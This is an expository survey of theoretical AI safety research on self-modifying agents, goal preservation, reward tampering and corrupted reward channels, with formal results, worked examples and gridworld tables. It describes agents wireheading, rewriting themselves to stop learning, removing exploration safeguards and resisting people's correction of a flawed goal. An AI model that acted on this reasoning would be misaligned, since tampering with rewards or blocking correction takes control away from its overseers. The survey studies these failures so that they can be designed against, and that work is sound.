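Suppose an agent starts with exactly the utility function its designers intended. A robot with arms can in principle reach its own computer, and a capable program may find a way to edit its own code. The agent might then choose a goal that is easier to satisfy. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that it wouldn't, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self is still working towards it, and he called this a basic drive towards goal preservation.

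*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) studies agents modelled on AIXI that can modify their own code, in environments that can read the code but not change it. It introduces the Simpleton Gambit, which offers an agent very high utility if it turns itself into a "simpleton" that takes the same default action forever. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, a utility maximiser would accept, since by definition no other action offers as much utility. If it was wrong about the offer, it would end up with very little utility and be unable to change course. Ring and Orseau call agents "mortal" if they can rewrite themselves so that they no longer pursue their utility function.

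If the offer brings about something that has value under the agent's present utility function, accepting is an efficient way to pursue the agent's goal. If the offer instead replaces that function with one that is easy to satisfy, whether accepting is a mistake depends on which function the agent uses to judge the offer.

A commenter on Heinisch's post illustrates this with a two-move game. The agent sends A or B, then A or B again. Its current utility function assigns 10 to AA, −1 to AB, 0 to BA and 1 to BB. Between the moves, a program will swap the values of AA and AB.

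An agent that doesn't foresee the swap sends A, expecting to send A again. After the swap it prefers B, so the outcome is AB, which is worth −1 under the original function. An agent that judges outcomes by its later function also sends A, because AB is worth 10 under that function. An agent that foresees the swap but judges by its present function sends B. It knows that its second move will be B whatever it does now, and it prefers BB to AB.

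### Three value functions

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines these three attitudes formally and proves what follows from each. In its model, the first part of every action affects the world, and the second part selects the policy the agent will use from the next step on. In another version, the second part selects the next utility function instead. An agent that selects its current policy or utility function again leaves itself unmodified. Ordinary learning doesn't count as modification, because a policy is already a rule for responding to every possible history.

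The agent can make any modification at any time. This exaggerates what a real machine could do, but a guarantee for this agent then also applies to agents with fewer opportunities to modify themselves. Everitt and colleagues also assume that utility functions and beliefs don't depend on the modifications, so the agent incurs no penalty for rewriting its code and doesn't directly change its next percept by doing so.

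Write uₜ for the agent's utility function at step t and hₖ for the history up to step k. The three value functions are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{hedonistic:}\quad&\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]\\ \text{ignorant:}\quad&\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]\\ \text{realistic:}\quad&\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{re}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]\end{aligned}$$

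The expectation marked "ig" is calculated as if the policy under evaluation will choose every later action, whatever modifications the agent makes. The expectation marked "re" accounts for each new policy taking over as soon as the agent installs it. The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant and realistic agents both use their current utility function, but only the realistic one foresees how a modification will change its behaviour.

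Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug. Typing a certain command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that the discount factor γ is 0.9 and that the agent's chess brings an average utility of 0.6 per step. After the switch, it would have no reason to prefer good moves to bad ones, and its play would be worth only 0.1 per step by the original function. It makes the same chess move at the current step whether or not it switches. These value functions don't divide by the sum of the discounts, so the highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

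| Agent | Value of keeping the chess goal | Value of switching to "always 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps |

If a hedonistic agent switches to the constant function, it counts a utility of 1 at every step. The sum is 1/(1 − γ), which no policy can beat because utilities never exceed 1. This proves the first theorem, that switching is optimal for a hedonistic agent, whatever else it does. Everitt and colleagues suggest that in the worst case the agent would then care only about surviving to enjoy its utility, and that in milder cases it wouldn't mind being shut down. They don't work out when each would happen.

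The ignorant agent values both options at 6 because it predicts that it will play good chess in either case. The second theorem is that two policies have the same ignorant value if they differ only in one modification. Both values are calculated over the same futures, because the agent's beliefs, its utility function and the later actions it predicts do not depend on the modification. The agent therefore has no motive either to rewrite itself or to refrain, and it may rewrite itself by accident. If it does, its chess will be worth 1.5 by the original utility function, not the 6 it expected. Everitt and colleagues note that agents are typically ignorant if their designers assume that actions can never affect the agent itself, an assumption built into AIXI's definition.

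The realistic agent expects 0.6 from the current move and 0.1 from each later one, so switching is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. Under the third theorem, if the agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function.

The proof is by induction. Suppose that the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would choose badly after some percept e′. Because the model gives every percept a probability above zero, installing the new policy has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the original one, so an agent that is choosing optimally doesn't install it. Any policy it does install will choose optimally at the next step, where the same argument applies.

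The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. The theorem covers only histories that the agent's choices can lead to, so a new policy might still behave badly in a situation that should never come up.

Hibbard had already proved a weaker version, in which an agent modifies itself only if it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues point out that this proves only that some optimal policy avoids self-modification, which is also true for ignorant agents. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. They also concede that a realistic agent's good performance by its original utility function is "nearly tautological", since that is what its value function measures. The result is more useful as a diagnosis, because it shows that a small difference in how designers define value can cause an agent to lose its goal, even if its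 planning is perfect.

Goal preservation doesn't prevent wireheading, because the theorem applies to whatever utility function the agent starts with. The chess agent's initial function counts rewards. If the agent is realistic, it won't replace that function, but it may still tamper with the chess program to get rewards without winning. Designers therefore need both a realistic agent and a utility function that measures outcomes in the world rather than rewards.

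### Agents that plan imperfectly

The proof requires the agent to choose the best option at every step. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if its choices can fall short of the best by up to ε. They find that in the worst case, the value it loses from step t onwards is, up to a constant factor,

$$\min\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

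The loss grows exponentially because of discounting. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. A modification that destroys all value from about step 917 onwards loses 100 when it takes effect, but discounted to step 1, the loss is only 0.01. An agent with ε = 0.01 may therefore accept it. With γ = 0.9 and the same ε, the agent can lose everything by about step 67.

Errors in what the agent knows don't compound in this way. Tětek and colleagues show that a self-modifying agent that plans perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, world model or discount loses no more in the worst case than a similar agent that can't modify itself. The loss may still be large from the start. An agent with a world-model error of 0.001 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99 can lose about 18 of the 100 units of utility available, by their formula.

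These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do this badly. Their model also leaves out people who might correct the agent. But any machine that approximates AIXI will plan imperfectly, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it just because its planning is close to perfect.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, which Everitt and colleagues name as the next assumption to relax. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines agents that approve a modification only after proving something about its effects. Such an agent has to reason about a system at least as complicated as itself, and logic limits how far it can trust its own reasoning. If its rules for trusting that reasoning are too strong, they become inconsistent and it may approve obviously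 bad changes, but if they are too weak, it can't approve obviously good ones.

### Keeping the wrong goal

The proof of the third theorem does not require the original utility function to be a good one. If the designers made a mistake in it, the agent would judge a corrected function much as the realistic chess player judged "always 1", because its future self would pursue something else and its present goal would suffer. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent will resist correction. The theorem covers only the changes an agent makes to itself, so this conclusion goes informally beyond it, but the step is small. If the agent expects to lose by a change, it has a reason to prevent other people from making it.

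The same reasoning can defeat the designers' safeguards. They might have the agent occasionally try random actions so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. Random actions usually lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove the rule that produces them. The designers might also let the utility function change as the agent learns what people want. A realistic agent would judge those future changes by its current utility function and rewrite itself to stop learning.

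Everitt and colleagues do not settle where a good utility function would come from, and they note that safety against self-modification helps little if the original function is bad. They think having the agent learn what to value is a promising approach. Given their theorem, the agent would have to learn by changing its beliefs about a fixed goal, without changing the goal itself.

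## Treating reward as evidence about an unknown goal

An agent can have a fixed goal but be uncertain what it is, so that learning changes only its beliefs. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent of this kind. It considers many candidate utility functions U, and its history determines how probable each one is. It chooses the action

$$a:=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}P(h\mid a)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

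where h runs over the complete histories that could follow. The agent scores each possible future by the beliefs about its goal that it would hold in that future.

The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* explains this with a drone that delivers a sandwich to its owner, who is equally likely to be at home or at work. Delivering to the right address is worth 1, delivering to the wrong one is worth 0, and asking the owner first subtracts 0.1. If the drone judges its options by its present beliefs, either address is worth 0.5 whether or not it asks, so asking appears only to lose 0.1. If it uses the beliefs it will have after the reply, asking first is worth 0.9.

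Scoring by future beliefs can also give an agent a reason to tamper. The post gives the example of a magic button that rewrites people's brains. If people supply the evidence about the goal, an agent might gain by pressing the button, because they might then say that the goal was something easy. According to the post, Dewey's agent can't deliberately raise the probability of a utility function if its beliefs are "well-behaved". The difficulty is finding a condition that designers can enforce.

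### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed such a condition in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, for an agent that learns its goal from rewards. In their model, the agent takes one action a, which leads to a state s. A human or a program with the true utility function u* then gives an inner reward ř = u*(s). The state includes the condition of the agent's sensors, which may alter this reward, so the agent observes only r = dₛ(ř), where dₛ is the sensors' effect on the reward in state s. Intact sensors leave the reward unchanged, while a sensor that always reads 1 turns every reward into 1.

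The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, B, covers what will happen: B(s | a) is the probability that an action leads to a state, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing a reward there. The second, C, covers the goal: C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. C also predicts rewards, since C(r | s) is the combined weight of all the candidates that give state s a utility of r. After observing r, the agent discards every candidate that gives the state a different utility:

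$$C(u\mid s,r)=\frac{C(u)\,[u(s)=r]}{C(r\mid s)}$$

The square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The value of an action is its expected utility by the beliefs that the agent will have after seeing the reward:

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)$$

An agent that simply maximises this value is no safer than one that maximises reward. Every candidate utility function consistent with the observation gives the state a utility of exactly r, so their weighted average is also r, and V(a) becomes the expected reward. The agent can therefore tamper with its reward signal and take the resulting reward as evidence that it has achieved its goal.

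### Restricting the agent's actions

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to let the agent choose only consistency-preserving actions. An action is consistency-preserving if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that the action could lead to. This means the rewards the agent expects to observe must match those predicted by its beliefs about the goal. A sensor stuck at 1 usually breaks this equality, because B then assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns it a lower probability. The designers don't have to list the actions that count as wireheading or find the sensors in the agent's model of the world.

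The theorem is that, for any consistency-preserving action,

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

This formula contains no reward. The agent values states by its present beliefs about the goal, so it gains nothing by changing the evidence. The proof substitutes the formula for C(u | s, r) into the value function. B(r | s) in the numerator cancels C(r | s) in the denominator, which leaves C(u)[u(s) = r]. Each utility function gives a state exactly one reward, so summing over r leaves C(u).

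The cancellation shows that an agent's average belief after seeing the evidence must equal its belief before seeing it. Everitt and Hutter adapted this principle, the conservation of expected ethics, from *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015). The agent can still learn. For example, you don't learn whether there is milk in the fridge when you decide to look, but you do when you see it.

The algebra requires only the restriction, but the agent also depends on three assumptions. First, B and C must agree in every state where the sensors are intact, so that honest actions qualify. Second, at least one action must qualify, or the agent has nothing to choose. Third, the signal must stay honest unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. The proof doesn't use this last assumption, but Everitt and Hutter need it to argue that the agent will learn the true utility function.

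### An example with two candidate goals

Suppose a robot can either file some papers and leave its reward signal alone, or shred them and fix the signal at 1. One candidate utility function, with weight 0.7, assigns 1 to filing and 0 to shredding. The other, with weight 0.3, does the reverse.

| Agent | Value of filing, honest signal | Value of shredding, signal fixed at 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
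| Reward maximiser | 0.7 | 1 | Shreds |
| Unrestricted value learner | 0.7 | 1 | Shreds |
| Restricted value learner | 0.7 | Not allowed | Files |

If the robot files the papers, the probability of a reward of 1 is 0.7 under both B and C. If it shreds them, the probability is 1 under B but only 0.3 under C, and 0.3 is also what shredding is worth by the robot's present beliefs. For the unrestricted learner, receiving a reward of 1 after shredding would rule out the first candidate goal and make the second certain, so it would conclude that shredding had been the goal all along. The restricted learner can't choose to shred, because B and C give different probabilities for the reward.

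Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states, ten candidate utility functions and rewards from −3 to 3. The reward maximiser always chose a state in which its reward signal was stuck at 3. The restricted agent chose only among consistency-preserving actions, and under most settings these all led to states with an undistorted signal.

Having the agent maximise the formula in the theorem directly would work over a single step but cause problems over many. If the agent kept using the original C, it would never learn. If it updated C, its goal would change slightly at each step, so it would have the same reason to stop its own learning as any agent that protects its current goal. The restricted learner is meant to avoid this problem by planning with its future beliefs, but Everitt and Hutter proved their theorem only for one action and one reward.

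### Where the restriction is too strict or too loose

The restriction applies to every state that an action might lead to, however unlikely. If filing the papers has a one-in-a-billion chance of jamming the sensor at 1, filing doesn't qualify. For every action, AIXI's mixture includes environments in which that action damages the sensor, so an agent with AIXI's beliefs might have no permitted action. Everitt and Hutter ask, without answering, whether the equality could instead hold only on average or approximately.

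New knowledge can cause the same problem. Suppose the robot reads an email and becomes certain that its owner wants the papers filed. B is now certain that filing will give a reward of 1. If C doesn't take the email into account, it still predicts 0.7, and the restriction forbids filing, even though it is the one action everybody wants.

Some tampering also meets the condition. If high and low rewards were equally likely beforehand, a signal that swaps them qualifies, because the swap leaves the probabilities unchanged. The agent would then learn the opposite of the truth. The theorem shows only that the agent has no motive to make the swap, and only when it has no later action to take.

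Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, extend the idea to many steps. A separate component, the reward predictor, learns a reward function from data that people provide, and the agent may follow a policy only if it doesn't expect the policy to change the predictor's beliefs on average. They prove that an agent under a strict version of this test has no direct incentive to corrupt the data, meaning it doesn't prefer a policy merely because false data would lead the predictor to assign higher rewards. They acknowledge that sometimes no policy will pass, for instance if the agent can predict exactly what the predictor will learn.

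*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses a chess game to show why keeping the average belief fixed isn't enough. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can invert the goal, so that it wants its opponent to win. Either way, "white wins" and "black wins" each have a one-half probability of becoming its goal, so the average belief doesn't change. The agent inverts the goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The strict version of the 2018 test would prevent this, because it must hold for every possible sequence of actions and observations. But it would also rule out playing without inverting the goal, since an agent that has seen the coin land knows which goal it is about to receive.

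### Judging plans by the current reward function

Designers can also make the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, even if that function may later change. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call this current-reward-function optimisation in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code. Let Θₜ be the reward function installed in the agent at step t. An ordinary agent planning at step k adds up the rewards R(Sₜ; Θₜ) that it will receive in future states Sₜ. The modified agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead, so it gains nothing from the higher numbers a replacement function would produce.

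As with the realistic and ignorant chess players, the result depends on whether the agent foresees how replacing its reward function would change its later behaviour. If it does, it protects its current function, even from people who want to correct it. If it doesn't, it has no reason to change the function or to prevent a change. This leaves people free to correct mistakes, although the same ignorance was a weakness in the chess player.

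Everitt and colleagues derive these results from causal influence diagrams, which have an arrow wherever one variable can affect another. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a path of arrows runs from its actions through that variable to its reward. A diagram can therefore prove that a motive is absent, but not that one is present. The proofs hold only if the designers were right to leave out the arrows they did. One assumption, for example, is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the reward function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

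An agent that ignores future changes also fails to use what it knows. The 2018 report describes an agent that knows people disapprove of stealing before its reward predictor has learned this. The agent steals anyway, because its current reward function permits it, and stops only after people correct the predictor. Such an agent can also fall into a loop by accident. If an action inserts false data that assigns the highest reward to repeating that action, the updated predictor will lead the agent to repeat it.

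### Goals that the agent cannot influence

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if facts about the environment settle what the goal is, and the agent's actions affect only how much it finds out. Formally, there must be a fixed probability P(R | ν) for each reward function R in each environment ν, such that for every complete history h

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\nu}P(R\mid\nu)\,P(\nu\mid h)$$

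Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Success is worth 10 if the goal is to be a banker and 1 if it is to be a doctor. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals the goal without affecting it, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. They call this process riggable, because the agent can shift its expected goal. If the parents' answers are independent and equally likely to be either career, the process isn't riggable, but it is still influenceable, because the goal depends on whom the child asks when the parents disagree.

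Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove that if a process is riggable, its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best agent chooses a policy that is certain to be worse according to all of them. For example, suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both goals. The child still asks her and gets 9, instead of asking the father and getting 1.

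In a small grid version of the example, each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and an agent that hasn't asked a parent gives the banker and doctor reward functions half weight each. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids them and takes the banker's money. By its own calculation it scores 4.9, but by the doctor's reward function it scores −0.1. Going straight for the stethoscope would have scored 0.9 by that function. The agent can predict the parents' answer, but the answer affects how it weights the goals only if it asks.

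There are two main ways to build an uninfluenceable process. In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and uses what people say and do as evidence about it. In counterfactual learning, the agent uses the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed some harmless default policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the person would have written.

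Everitt and colleagues compare these designs in a grid world where the agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function rewards rocks instead. The agent gets the right function if it visits the user's square. It can also change the function by stepping on two switches.

| Agent | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Maximises observed reward | Uses the switches so that both rocks and diamonds bring reward, then collects both |
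| Uses its current reward function and foresees changes | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores future changes | Doesn't avoid the user, gets corrected, and collects diamonds |
| Learns the intended function directly | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Uses the counterfactual function | Predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds |

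The direct learner succeeds here because it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy. Under the diagram's assumptions, its only reason to influence the user's data is to make them more informative. It therefore has no reason to forge the data, but it could still have a reason to interrogate the user forcefully.

### What the designers still have to get right

All the value learners need a set of candidate goals that gives the true utility function some weight, because no amount of evidence can raise a weight of zero. Everitt and Hutter show how to work out the weights, C, from the agent's predictions in a few states where the designers know the reward is accurate. Each state gives a set of linear equations for the weights, and in their simulation two well-chosen states were enough for ten candidates. They have no comparable method for an infinite set, such as all computable utility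 functions.

A large set may also include the function "whatever the reward signal reads". This candidate fits every reward the agent receives, whether or not the signal has been corrupted, so no reward can be evidence against it. It corresponds to the model in which reward is whatever the camera records. Everitt and Hutter think its prior weight may be too small to matter, but they don't prove it. Excluding such functions would guarantee that no candidate assigns value to tampering for its own sake, but the designers would need to know which part of the agent's model represents its sensors.

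The direct learner needs a correct rule for how the intended goal produces the data, including data that the agent has tampered with. It can't learn this rule from experience, because it never observes the intended goal. A common assumption is that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, but a forged record needn't look like anyone's rational action. If the rule is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Even with a correct rule, the agent may not be able to tell from reward data alone whether a state is good or merely corrupts the signal.

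Counterfactual learning doesn't need this rule, but the agent must be able to predict what would have happened under the default policy. It may also ignore a real correction that people wouldn't have made under that policy, such as a response to something the agent did.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle much of it in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which the agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if nobody will change that process. If the learning went wrong, people could replace it with a fixed reward function, and the agent would have no reason to stop them. Their argument again rests on the diagrams, and they leave developing a practical algorithm and testing it where tampering is possible to later work.

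## Learning when the reward signal may be corrupted

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved how badly a corrupted reward signal can mislead an agent, even one that treats reward only as evidence, and proposed two ways around the problem. They studied finite Markov decision processes, not AIXI, so the agent always knows which of a limited number of states it is in.

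The paper belongs to the same research programme as the work on AIXI. Hutter and Orseau are among its authors, its agents weigh possible worlds as AIXI does, and its experiments run in Aslanides's AIXIjs software. Its setting is simpler than AIXI's, which makes it possible to calculate how much a deceived agent loses.

### True reward, observed reward and regret

Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which is the reward the designers meant to give. The agent sees only the observed reward R̂(s). A corruption function Cₛ produces it from the true one, much as the sensors do in value reinforcement learning:

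$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

In an uncorrupted state, the observed reward equals the true reward. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads 1. The definition of corruption also covers badly written reward functions. In a boat-racing game, an agent got a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

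Corruption is worse than ordinary noise, because repeated measurements don't average it out. The shower gives a reading of 1 every time.

Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than a policy that knows which world it is in. Regret averaged over time lies between 0 and 1. Worst-case regret is the agent's highest regret across the possible worlds.

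### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes cakes. Both readings may be accurate, or the shower may be worth 0 and baking 1, with the sensor reversing both. The robot sees the same readings in either world, so it behaves the same way, even though the two worlds require opposite behaviour.

Everitt and colleagues construct such a mirror image for any world by replacing each true reward r with 1 − r and adjusting the corruption function so that the readings stay the same. The agent's true rewards in the two worlds then add up to one per step, whatever policy it follows. Over 100 steps, a robot that earns 70 in one world earns 30 in the other. The best policy would earn 100 in either world, so the robot's regret is 30 in the first and 70 in the second, and no robot can get its regret below 50 in both.

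Everitt and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. They summarise this as showing that no agent can outperform a random one. That claim is slightly stronger than the theorem, because a random policy's worst-case regret can be more than half that of the worst policy.

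### Why limiting the corruption is not enough

The theorem means designers have to assume something about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are safe, such as those where the robot is back in the lab, and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They don't limit how large the error in a corrupt state can be, because in the cases that matter a worthless state may show the maximum reward.

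They also make the task easy. The agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state. High rewards are also common. For any threshold δ, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

An ordinary reward maximiser can still fail almost completely. Suppose there are 100 risky states with observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The state with an observed reward of 1 has a true reward of 0.01, the state with an observed reward of 0.01 has a true reward of 1, and the other 98 observed rewards are correct. The agent explores all the states, settles in the one with the highest observed reward, and earns a true reward of 0.01 per step when it could have earned 1. Its average regret approaches 0.99. In general, Everitt and colleagues prove that the regret can approach 1 − 1/n, where n is the number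 of risky states.

The same result holds for an agent that maximises expected true reward and uses its observations only as evidence. Once this agent has visited every state, it will usually expect one of them to have the highest true reward. But in another possible world, which fits all the observed rewards and has only two corrupt states, that state has the lowest true reward. The agent may consider this world improbable, but no further observation can rule it out.

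The theorem shows that such worlds exist but does not show that they are common. However, a reward maximiser is particularly prone to being misled by corrupted rewards, because it seeks the highest observed reward and corruption is one way to produce it.

### Checking one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so it has no other evidence that could contradict an inflated reading. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled when the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen might ask someone there whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption depends on the state in which the agent receives a report, not on the state the report is about.

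Suppose that at most one location is corrupt, and the robot gets three reports about the shower:

| Where the robot receives the report | Reported value of standing in the shower |
|---|---|
| Shower | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0 |
| Hallway | 0 |

If the true value were 1, both the kitchen and the hallway would be corrupt, which breaks the assumption, so the value must be 0. With reports from only the shower and the kitchen, the robot couldn't tell which one was wrong.

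The general condition is that the agent can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q of the observations can be false, so most of them are true. Everitt and colleagues prove that under this condition an agent can learn the entire true reward function in finite expected time, and that the average regret of the evidence-based agent falls to zero.

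The proof has the agent explore at random, and its bound on the time needed is very large. For ten states, four actions and an expected journey of at most five steps between any two states, the bound is about 21 billion steps. Real agents might learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the condition only if there is no corruption. Everitt and colleagues think learning from stories could meet it, because people can tell a story about any state from almost anywhere. They think careful human evaluations that the agent receives in a safe place could meet it too.

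Assistance games are a borderline case, because the machine learns from a person's action mainly about states that it could soon reach. In one example, the machine always sees the person choose to stay in the second of two states. Either the person prefers that state, or the machine misperceives the person's actions whenever it is there. The first state provides no evidence either way. If the machine considers misperception less likely, it stays in the second state forever, possibly with maximum regret. An agent can therefore wirehead even if it does not aim to forge evidence. Everitt and colleagues note that their example is much more contrived than the one for a reward maximiser, so these machines may be less vulnerable.

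### Choosing at random among good states

Designers can't always provide enough independent reports. The other remedy, quantilisation, uses only the ordinary reward signal but makes the agent optimise less hard. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the method. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem quantilisation addresses with a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

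In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there. If at most q of the |S| states are corrupt and the task is easy in the sense above, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|). The average regret is then at most

$$1-\Big(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\Big)^2$$

With 100 states of which 4 are corrupt, √(4/100) is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8 and the regret is at most 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. In the proof's worst case, 20 states reach the threshold. The 4 corrupt states have a true reward of 0, and the other 16 have a true reward of 0.8. The agent has a 16 in 20 chance of picking an uncorrupted state, so its expected true reward is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

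Choosing the threshold means balancing the risk of picking a corrupt state against the risk of picking an honest state with low reward. At a threshold of 0.9, the list may contain only ten states, four of them corrupt, and the guaranteed reward falls to 0.54. At 0.5, the agent picks an honest state at least 92 per cent of the time, but that state may be worth only 0.5, so the guaranteed reward is just 0.46.

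These guarantees are averages over the agent's random choice. In the worst case above, one agent in five settles permanently in a corrupt state. That is a great improvement on a maximiser that is certain to do so, but it would help little if a single failure were catastrophic.

Randomness helps because the corrupt states may be the ones a maximiser prefers. Choosing at random would achieve nothing if corruption were spread randomly across states. The kind of randomness also matters, because an agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one still spends most of its time in a corrupt state that looks best, especially if many actions lead there.

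Taylor's original quantiliser chooses from the better part of some trusted range of behaviour, such as what people do, instead of choosing evenly among states. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that an agent choosing from the top tenth of human actions takes any particular action at most ten times as often as people do. If human behaviour has an average hidden harm of 0.01, the agent's average hidden harm is at most 0.1. This bound holds only if the measured reward never underestimates how good an action is. Otherwise, large hidden benefits could offset large hidden harms in the human average, and the agent might select the harmful actions.

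Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with a flawed reward. On all three, the quantilisers did better than agents that fully optimised the reward, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human demonstrations on only one. On the pinball task, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

### The gridworld experiments

Everitt and colleagues compared three kinds of agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, where the observed and true rewards were both 0.9, and empty tiles, which gave 0.1. Each agent did 100 runs of a million steps each.

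The first agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state, and took a random action one time in ten. The second used softmax Q-learning, which chooses actions with higher estimated values more often. The third was the quantiliser, run with three thresholds. The table gives average observed reward, then average true reward.

| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
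|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 / 0.01 | 0.92 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.67 / 0.03 | 0.67 / 0.07 | 0.66 / 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.84 / 0.38 | 0.93 / 0.59 | 0.92 / 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.94 / 0.13 | 0.93 / 0.62 | 0.93 / 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.98 / 0.05 | 0.94 / 0.50 | 0.92 / 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. It appeared to do as well as the quantiliser if one looked only at observed rewards. The quantiliser's true reward varied greatly between runs, as expected of an agent that settles on either a goal tile or the corrupt one.

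The regret bound doesn't apply to this grid, because it requires at least five of the 25 tiles to be worth 0.8 or more and there were never more than four. All three thresholds admit the same tiles, the goals and the corrupt one, so they should perform equally well. Choosing evenly among those tiles gives an expected true reward of 0.45 with one goal, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. With two and four goals, the results are close to these figures, but with one goal, two of the three results are far below 0.45. Everitt and colleagues don't explain the difference.

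### From finite processes to general agents

The no-free-lunch theorem covers every policy that chooses actions from the history, so it applies to AIXI. Allowing a wider class of environments cannot improve the worst case.

The positive results don't carry over easily to AIXI. Cross-checking and quantilisation both rely on the agent visiting every state, but AIXI has to allow for infinitely many states, which make this impossible, and for traps, which make it dangerous. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows which state it is in and that the corruption in each state never changes. They leave open what happens if the agent can be wrong about its state, or can create new corruption by building a delusion box. Even within finite processes, their quantiliser for tasks where the agent can't just stay in one good state is impractical, because it has to estimate the value of every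 fixed policy. A 25-tile grid with five actions has about 3 × 10¹⁷ of these, not counting policies that choose at random.

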